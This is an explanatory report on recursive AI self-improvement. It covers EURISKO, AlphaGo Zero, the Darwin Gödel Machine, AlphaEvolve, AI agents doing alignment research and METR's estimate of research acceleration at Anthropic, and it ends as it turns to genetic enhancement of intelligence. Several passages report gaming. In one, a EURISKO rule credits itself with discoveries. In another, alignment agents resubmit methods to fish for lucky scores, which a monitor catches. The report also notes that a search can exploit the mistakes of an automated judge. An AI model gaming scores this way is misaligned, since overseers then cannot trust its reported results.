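The results depend heavily on what the experimenters let the system change. Some systems can revise only the instructions and tools that a language model uses. Others can choose how to train a different model, and a few adjust their own *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

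### EURISKO and AlphaGo Zero

Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO around 1980. His earlier program, AM, had rediscovered many concepts of elementary mathematics with a fixed set of rules of thumb, but it stopped making discoveries when it reached concepts the rules did not suit. EURISKO could revise its rules because it stored them in the same form as the concepts they worked on. Its best-known success was in a naval war game in which players design fleets under a budget. Lenat entered EURISKO's fleets in the American championship in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. But he had sorted through the program's output between runs, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

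EURISKO soon gave one of the first rules it created almost the highest possible value. Lenat found that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The larger problem was that useful changes became rare. Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded in 1984 that AM had worked because its concepts were very short Lisp programs, and a small random edit to such a program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. Most random edits to rules of thumb, however, produce nonsense. Lenat came to think that a program needed a great deal of common knowledge to make sensible changes, and he spent the following decades entering such knowledge by hand.

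AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, changed its own weights. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. At each turn, a search looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's move and the eventual winner. The better network made the next search stronger, and the process repeated over millions of games.

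The feedback loop made the program superhuman at Go without improving its ability to design Go programs. DeepMind's researchers had chosen the learning method, the network design and the search procedure, and the loop changed none of them.

In practice this was a capability gain, since no realistic number of copies of the untrained network could have beaten a professional. But on the strictest definition it was an efficiency gain, because a computer of unlimited size could play perfect Go by checking every possible continuation. Such a computer could do the same for any task with exact rules and a finite number of possibilities.

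### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. In practice, nobody can produce such proofs, for instance that a new search tool will improve a language model's performance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

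Their system changes a coding agent, meaning the Python code that gives a language model its instructions, tools and working procedure. The model itself stays fixed. On SWE-bench, a test that consists of fixing real bugs in open-source software, each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that scored well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
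3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to 200.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and raised the share of solved tasks from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They then tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark the agents had not evolved on.

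| Test | Agent evolved on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |

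Most of the improvements carried over, so the agents had learned more than tricks for one benchmark, though the rise from 20% to 24.5% is small enough to be luck. But the third row suggests that much of the gain came from fixing a poor starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer and more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it did no better in the starting agent. That agent had to view and rewrite whole files. The evolved one could view selected lines and replace a single phrase, which let both models use abilities they already had.

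The evolved agent used the same model as the starting agent, but it could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. This raises the score partly by using more computation, so some of the gain would probably disappear if the starting agent could do the same.

Two control runs tested whether the self-improvement loop mattered. In the first, the starting agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the modifications. Scores rose at first but quickly levelled off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest version, so one bad change held back every later version. The first control is the study's best evidence for recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

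The evolved agent matched the best open-source agent on SWE-bench but not the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have matched those too. They consider the fixed model an inherent limit, and suggest that a later version might rewrite its own training script and update the model, which would take far more computing power. The agents also could not change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

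Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have relaxed some of these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, because an agent that programs well may produce descendants that do not. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while it works on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents improve together by sharing experience. Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with gains in more than one field.

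All these systems avoid the problem that stopped EURISKO. A language model trained on millions of programs usually proposes changes that a programmer might try, so a much larger share of them work than if the edits were random.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on whatever program its user submits. A group of Gemini models proposes changes to the program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the better versions are used as the starting point for further proposals (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

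One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved is used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which the software has to divide into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the size of the blocks that made the program 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Using AlphaEvolve also cut the engineering work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

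Here AI helped to build its successor, but the gain was small. If all of the 1% came from this one piece of software, the software took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved around 5%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, ordinary research produces a 1% gain about every three days. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that feedback into the next version took months.

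Other results from 2025 were also efficiency gains. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing, and it made a central calculation in language models up to 32.5% faster. It also found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although the usual design software found the same improvement at a later stage.

AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics look more like capability gains. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. DeepMind also applied it to more than 50 open problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. The same models did worse when repeatedly asked to improve the original program than when allowed to build on earlier successes, so the search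 improved results beyond what more samples alone achieved.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system found better rules for managing a computer's short-term memory, while a similar effort by people had taken months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve also helped a neural network for managing power grids find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. It therefore made another AI system more successful as well as faster, though the power grid system can't help with AI research.

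Other groups can reproduce much of what AlphaEvolve achieved. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. If a similar system can be built from publicly available parts, AlphaEvolve alone is unlikely to put one company far ahead of the rest.

### AI systems as researchers

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

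The improvement in eleven months is very large, but a 52-fold speed-up is possible only when the starting code is very slow. Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training heavily, and AlphaEvolve reduced its training time by 1%. The comparison with people also covers only what one person achieves in about a working day, not what a team could achieve in a month. The faster code is an efficiency gain, since the small model learns only what it would have learned before. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold may still reflect a capability gain in Claude, if Opus 4 would not have come close to 52-fold with more attempts.

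Some experiments also let the AI choose the method. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

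Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader task. An alignment failure is unwanted behaviour such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or complying with a disguised harmful request. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and could see and build on one another's results. They could change the training method and data of a small open model, but not their own weights. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

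Scores rose on all ten failures. The best-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on ten benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

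Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap because the score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so an idea that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. Starting the agents from human ideas did not change how well they did, so the people's contribution was choosing the failures and the benchmarks.

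On all ten failures, the models also got somewhat worse at following instructions. On five, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, which the study's check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct the behaviour of a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, by changing only its training data. Its best solution raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The task is close to what an AI system would do when preparing its successor. However, the training improved the model's behaviour, not its capability or efficiency, so this kind of gain would not directly make the successor a better or faster researcher.

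*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. For each of two unpublished papers, the agents received the central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Using unpublished papers prevented the agents from finding the answers online. Each paper's own authors, who knew the question better than any outside reviewer would, graded the results. On both papers, the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research question, and the graders rejected their work.

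Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge an answer too harshly when it differs from their own. Still, the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had outscored 28 researchers in the alignment experiments. The alignment agents received a score after every attempt and could discard whatever failed, whereas the agents in the Kirgis tests had to judge for themselves whether a line of work was promising.

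### Why these systems need an automatic test

Trial and error works if something reliably picks out the better attempts. AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the alignment agents all try far more ideas than a person could review, and most of the ideas fail, so a program has to pick out the better ones. This places several limits on what these systems can improve.

One limit is the time each trial takes. A program can time a piece of code in seconds, which allows thousands of trials. The alignment agents' training runs took half an hour, which allowed hundreds. A trial on a full-sized model can take months. Chen and colleagues expect slow trials to be a problem even in their own field, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

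Imprecise measurement also limits these systems. An agent that solves half of all tasks will usually score between 36% and 64% on a sample of 50, so a search that keeps the highest scorer tends to choose an agent whose score was inflated by chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on Polyglot scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Large improvements are still detectable, but telling apart two agents that differ by one percentage point takes about 20,000 tasks if their results are independent, so more tasks are needed as the remaining improvements get smaller.

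The test also has to measure the right thing. One of EURISKO's rules raised its own value by claiming credit, without doing anything useful. In the alignment experiments, a monitor found that 39 of 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these, the agent retrained and resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but these agents made little effort to avoid detection. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at fixing bugs also gets better at modifying agents. This is plausible while the modifications are programming tasks, but less so if progress depends on deciding what to build.

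People have to write the test, which can be most of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. The experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the results.

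A model's judgement can replace an exact test. When Sonnet 5 trained the early version of Opus 4.8, its score came from an automated audit in which one AI system invents difficult situations and rates the resulting behaviour. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, another successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Both approaches let a system work on more kinds of tasks, but the search can then exploit the judge's mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute warns that when research is hard to check, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. It also expects AI systems that share training data to make similar mistakes, so adding AI reviewers would help less than adding human ones.

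### One program or a series of models

Sceptics conclude from such experiments that nobody has observed the process Good described. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that no system has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. He says that in every experiment designed to look for it, performance improved modestly for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and people defined what the system could search and what counted as success. He adds that spending on AI research keeps rising while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, have shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6.

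His description of the people's role is correct, but the rest is overstated. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still producing better agents after its 56th round. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, whatever happens to AI research.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They distinguish weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. They classify nearly all current systems as weak. As evidence, they cite studies in which language models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse without outside feedback on whether the answers are right. They also cite *model collapse*, in which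 models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of the original data. They explain these limits by arguing that a system needs a sufficiently complete description of itself to keep improving, and that current models lack one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's first control run suggests that the line between weak and strong is less sharp than this. The improved agents were better at improving agents, at least for a while and within limits that people had set. Human engineers improve language models every year without such an explanation, and an AI system could presumably do the same for its successor.

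The usual reply to the sceptics is that the self-improvement loop runs through successive models rather than within one program. On this view, an agent should be expected to level off when its model is fixed, because the next gain comes from a new model. The evolved agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 50% to 59.5% when Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reports that within two years new models went from solving a few percent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that its models are now good at this kind of work.

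The reply explains why experiments on a single program can't rule out an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that one is under way. Each new model also benefited from more computing power, more data and many people's work, and none of these experiments measures how much of its improvement came from the previous model. The clearest figure for a model's contribution to training its own family is from 2025, when AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Companies' records of how much of their research is now done by AI are also relevant to this question.

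The fact that people choose the goals also matters less than the sceptics suggest. DeepMind's researchers chose AlphaGo Zero's goal once, and the program still became far better at Go than they were. People could likewise choose a single goal for a series of models, such as making each one a better AI researcher than the last. Progress towards that goal would be hard to score. Kirgis and colleagues needed each paper's authors to judge one six-day attempt, whereas a search like AlphaEvolve's would need thousands of such judgements.

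## What AI laboratories report about their own research

In 2026, the leading AI companies began to publish figures on how much their models help build later ones. Hardly anybody disputes that the models help, but people disagree about what this means. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which covers an expert workshop from July 2025, some observers see it as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

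Counting lines of code measures how much work is done, while rating how much supervision an AI system needs comes closer to measuring its ability. Neither measures how fast the models are improving, which would have to change in an intelligence explosion. Only a few of the published figures directly concern that rate.

### Counting the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. (Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.) Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it uses AI assistance in practically all parts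 of the company.

The share of code that AI writes poorly measures how much AI contributes. A programmer who accepts one suggested line at a time can reach the same percentage as one who leaves an agent to work alone for hours. The share also can't exceed 100%, so Anthropic's figure has little room to rise however much Claude improves.

The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Output has also risen outside the company. In all of 2025, programmers saved about one billion changes on GitHub, the website that stores most of the world's software projects.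 By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year, but the world's software was probably not improving fourteen times as fast.

Part of the increase is work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of work overstates their value.

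Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's count, about 30,000 of the company's agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Storrs Hall's fanciful scenario from 2009 also had 30,000 machine researchers, but each of them could do a researcher's whole job, which Anthropic doesn't claim for Claude.

### Handing over larger parts of the job

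The R&D Automation Index, a prototype from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, tracks how much of the company's research Claude does and how independently. It uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The levels that matter most here are:

- **AL0:** AI plays no part in the work.
- **AL3:** AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
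- **AL4:** AI "leads", which means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

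This is better evidence about ability than a count of lines, because an AI system has to be more capable to need less direction. But the rating depends on where the rater draws the line between close direction and supervision. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, just below that line, so a slightly more generous rater could have reported a much higher share. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

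AI's share of the work can also rise while people do as much as before. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month by hand, then gets an AI system that leads 35 extra tasks the team would otherwise have skipped. AI now leads 26% of the work (35 out of 135 tasks), but people still do the original 100. If the extra tasks resemble the 800 fixes, research may be only slightly faster.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about research. Its staff collected 129 points in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

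These were moments when the person had chosen badly, so the test favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Both models faced the same moments, so the improvement between them still suggests that Claude is getting better at noticing when a line of work is going wrong, though this is much easier than choosing a good research project.

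OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such an intern would probably be at AL4 on Epoch's scale. OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI reports how long a task its system can do, while Anthropic reports the share of its work that Claude leads without saying how long the tasks are. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, although those tasks take people hours or days.

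### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons offer an outside check on such claims, because METR runs the same tasks on models from different companies. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic reports that a year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks. Anthropic says the time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

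It is harder to say when the trend accelerated. Anthropic's three examples imply a 22-fold increase in the first year and an 8-fold increase in the second, which looks like a slowdown. But in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR revised 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to only one hour. With that figure, the increases are 15-fold and 12-fold, and most of the apparent slowdown disappears.

The doubling time also depends on which models METR includes. In January 2026 it was about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At least part of the acceleration therefore came before AI agents could do much research, so something else must have caused that part, perhaps the reasoning models that Ho and Whitfill mentioned. A faster trend alone does not show that AI is speeding up its own development.

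The longest horizons have become hard to measure. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. This works well with many tasks on both sides of the crossing point. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move it by many hours. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR thought this upper limit was probably noise from limited data. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

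METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but they are expensive because someone has to find out how long each one takes a skilled person. A task that takes a month requires at least a month of skilled work, and even then, one person's time would be a rough guide to what is typical.

Opus 4.5's horizon was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as that of older models at 80%. Anthropic notes that the longer-term trend looks similar at both rates. But a researcher who wants to leave an agent alone overnight may care more about the 80% figure, particularly if mistakes are hard to spot.

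### Why output can rise much faster than progress

Studies of other companies have found large increases in code but much smaller effects on later stages of software development. A study by He and co-authors found that pull requests, the changes programmers submit for review, doubled at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by 30%.

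The simplest explanation is that writing code is only part of the job. Suppose it takes up 40% of the time on a research project, and the rest is spent choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI lets the team write code eight times as fast, the project takes 65% as long, so the team works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

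Extra output can also create extra work, since a team that writes eight times as much code may need someone to review eight times as much. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Claude does some of the reviewing. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on the company's website.

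The same arithmetic helps interpret the very large gains that Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls in which users of the company's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not a gain for the whole company. But the answers could be roughly accurate for some tasks even if overall progress sped up much less. If people do 55% of a project 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the project takes about half as long.

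Speeding up research does not speed up progress by the same amount either. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and better code shortens them only if it makes training more efficient. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work, which the growth model allows for. The most useful figures therefore measure the models' improvement directly.

### Whether progress has sped up

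Anthropic assesses whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, Anthropic again concluded that it had not reached the threshold, this time in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a model). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

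The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, a small METR team studied Anthropic's data on training, staffing and computing, including results from unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

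The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9 times. The result changes considerably with the choice of data and method:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
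| METR, using Anthropic's index and including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3–3) |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the lower figure of 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would make its models improve faster than the best models in the industry. Another is that METR's study included unreleased models only from Anthropic. If competitors also had better unreleased models, leaving them out would make the industry look slower than it was.

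METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7. This is slightly below Anthropic's threshold, but both numbers are uncertain enough that the true figure could be above it.

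METR's researchers lean towards thinking that Anthropic has reached its thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR believed the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration.

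The index could be misleading in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The benchmarks use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve faster at these than at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But the figure could underestimate the coming pace if Anthropic automates more of its research.

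### A higher level or a faster rate

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, who had earlier tried to calculate the returns to machine self-improvement, argued that AI's level had risen but its rate of improvement had not. A single year's data can obscure the difference. Suppose the best models normally gain 15 points a year on some index, and one new model scores 8 points above the trend. The index rises by 23 points that year, so progress appears to be about 1.5 times as fast. If the index rises by 15 points the following year, the models remain 8 points above the old trend but are improving no faster than before.

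Public data on the industry's best models support Naam's view. Epoch AI estimated that the top score on its index was rising by about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and by about 14 in data from September 2024 to September 2026. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, the second figure should have been roughly 20. thezvi, who expects very fast progress, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

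Anthropic takes the opposite view, that models are improving at an accelerating rate and that AI is already making the company much faster. METR's study, which appeared two months after Naam's article, gives this view some support, because including unreleased models makes the recent scores look less like a single jump. Those models finished training between July and October, so most of the evidence for a faster rate comes from a few months. The study weakens Naam's argument as it applies to Anthropic, but it doesn't show how long the faster rate will last.

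Anthropic argues that the acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. People would spend their time setting directions, a small share of the work, and each would direct far more work than before, which could produce a very large gain. But setting directions would then be a bottleneck, and the gains would keep compounding only if AI kept shrinking that bottleneck or made each human decision more valuable.

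METR found no evidence of important obstacles in algorithms, computing or data that might stop progress over the following twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Even a real doubling of the pace would not show that the loop had passed the threshold Cunningham and colleagues estimated, because a company could double its pace once by giving everyone a good coding agent and then continue at the new speed. Chan and colleagues think the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it with newer systems.

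### What outsiders can check

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's study and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This makes the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration particularly hard to assess, since many other things changed at the company over the same period. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

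ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promises a report with the company's own analysis. His defence is reasonable, but it also means that companies are least willing to share the evidence most relevant to whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

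Both organisations have interests in the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration supports that call. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access to their models, which it uses for free. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, which makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations biased the result.

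An outside review can also improve what a company reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, frame the questions differently and offer more detailed answer options.

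None of these figures comes from a comparison with similar researchers who worked without AI. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview, for example, is the median answer in a poll of 130 employees, who had to imagine working without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

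A company could get better evidence by having people work without AI for a month on some randomly chosen projects. This would show how much AI speeds up a project, but not how much it speeds up the company, because the people without AI would still use code and ideas that their colleagues had produced with it. The company would also lose more output to the experiment as the models improved. If AI makes a team several times as productive, a month without it would lose the company several months of work at the team's pre-AI pace.

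## How far genetics could raise human intelligence

Breeding the geniuses in Good's 1962 essay would have taken many human generations. Newer methods could be faster. Couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory, can already choose which embryo to use. Researchers have also proposed editing embryos, or putting cells through many rounds of selection before anyone is born. How much any of these methods could raise intelligence depends largely on how well people can predict it from DNA.

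### Thousands of small effects

IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) reports that the IQs of identical twins raised in separate homes correlate at 0.77, compared with 0.47 for ordinary siblings raised together and 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same home. Hsu is a physicist who later co-founded a company that tests embryos.

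Researchers use such comparisons to estimate *heritability*, the share of the variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. Hsu puts it above half for people who grew up in good conditions, but it can be much lower where many children lack food or schooling. High heritability doesn't mean that only genes can raise intelligence. Raw test scores rose by as much as 30 points in some places over about a century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

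Early genetic studies had small samples and found very few variants that affect intelligence, which suggests that intelligence is *polygenic*, meaning that a great many variants each have a tiny effect. Hsu estimated that about 10,000 variants matter, most of them fairly rare and slightly harmful, and that a difference of 15 IQ points corresponds to about 40 of them. These estimates are rough because the noise in his sample of several thousand people was somewhat larger than the effect he was trying to measure.

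### How well DNA predicts IQ

Researchers usually state the accuracy of a polygenic score as the share of variance it explains. If a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, the IQs of people with the same score still have a standard deviation of 14.2 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

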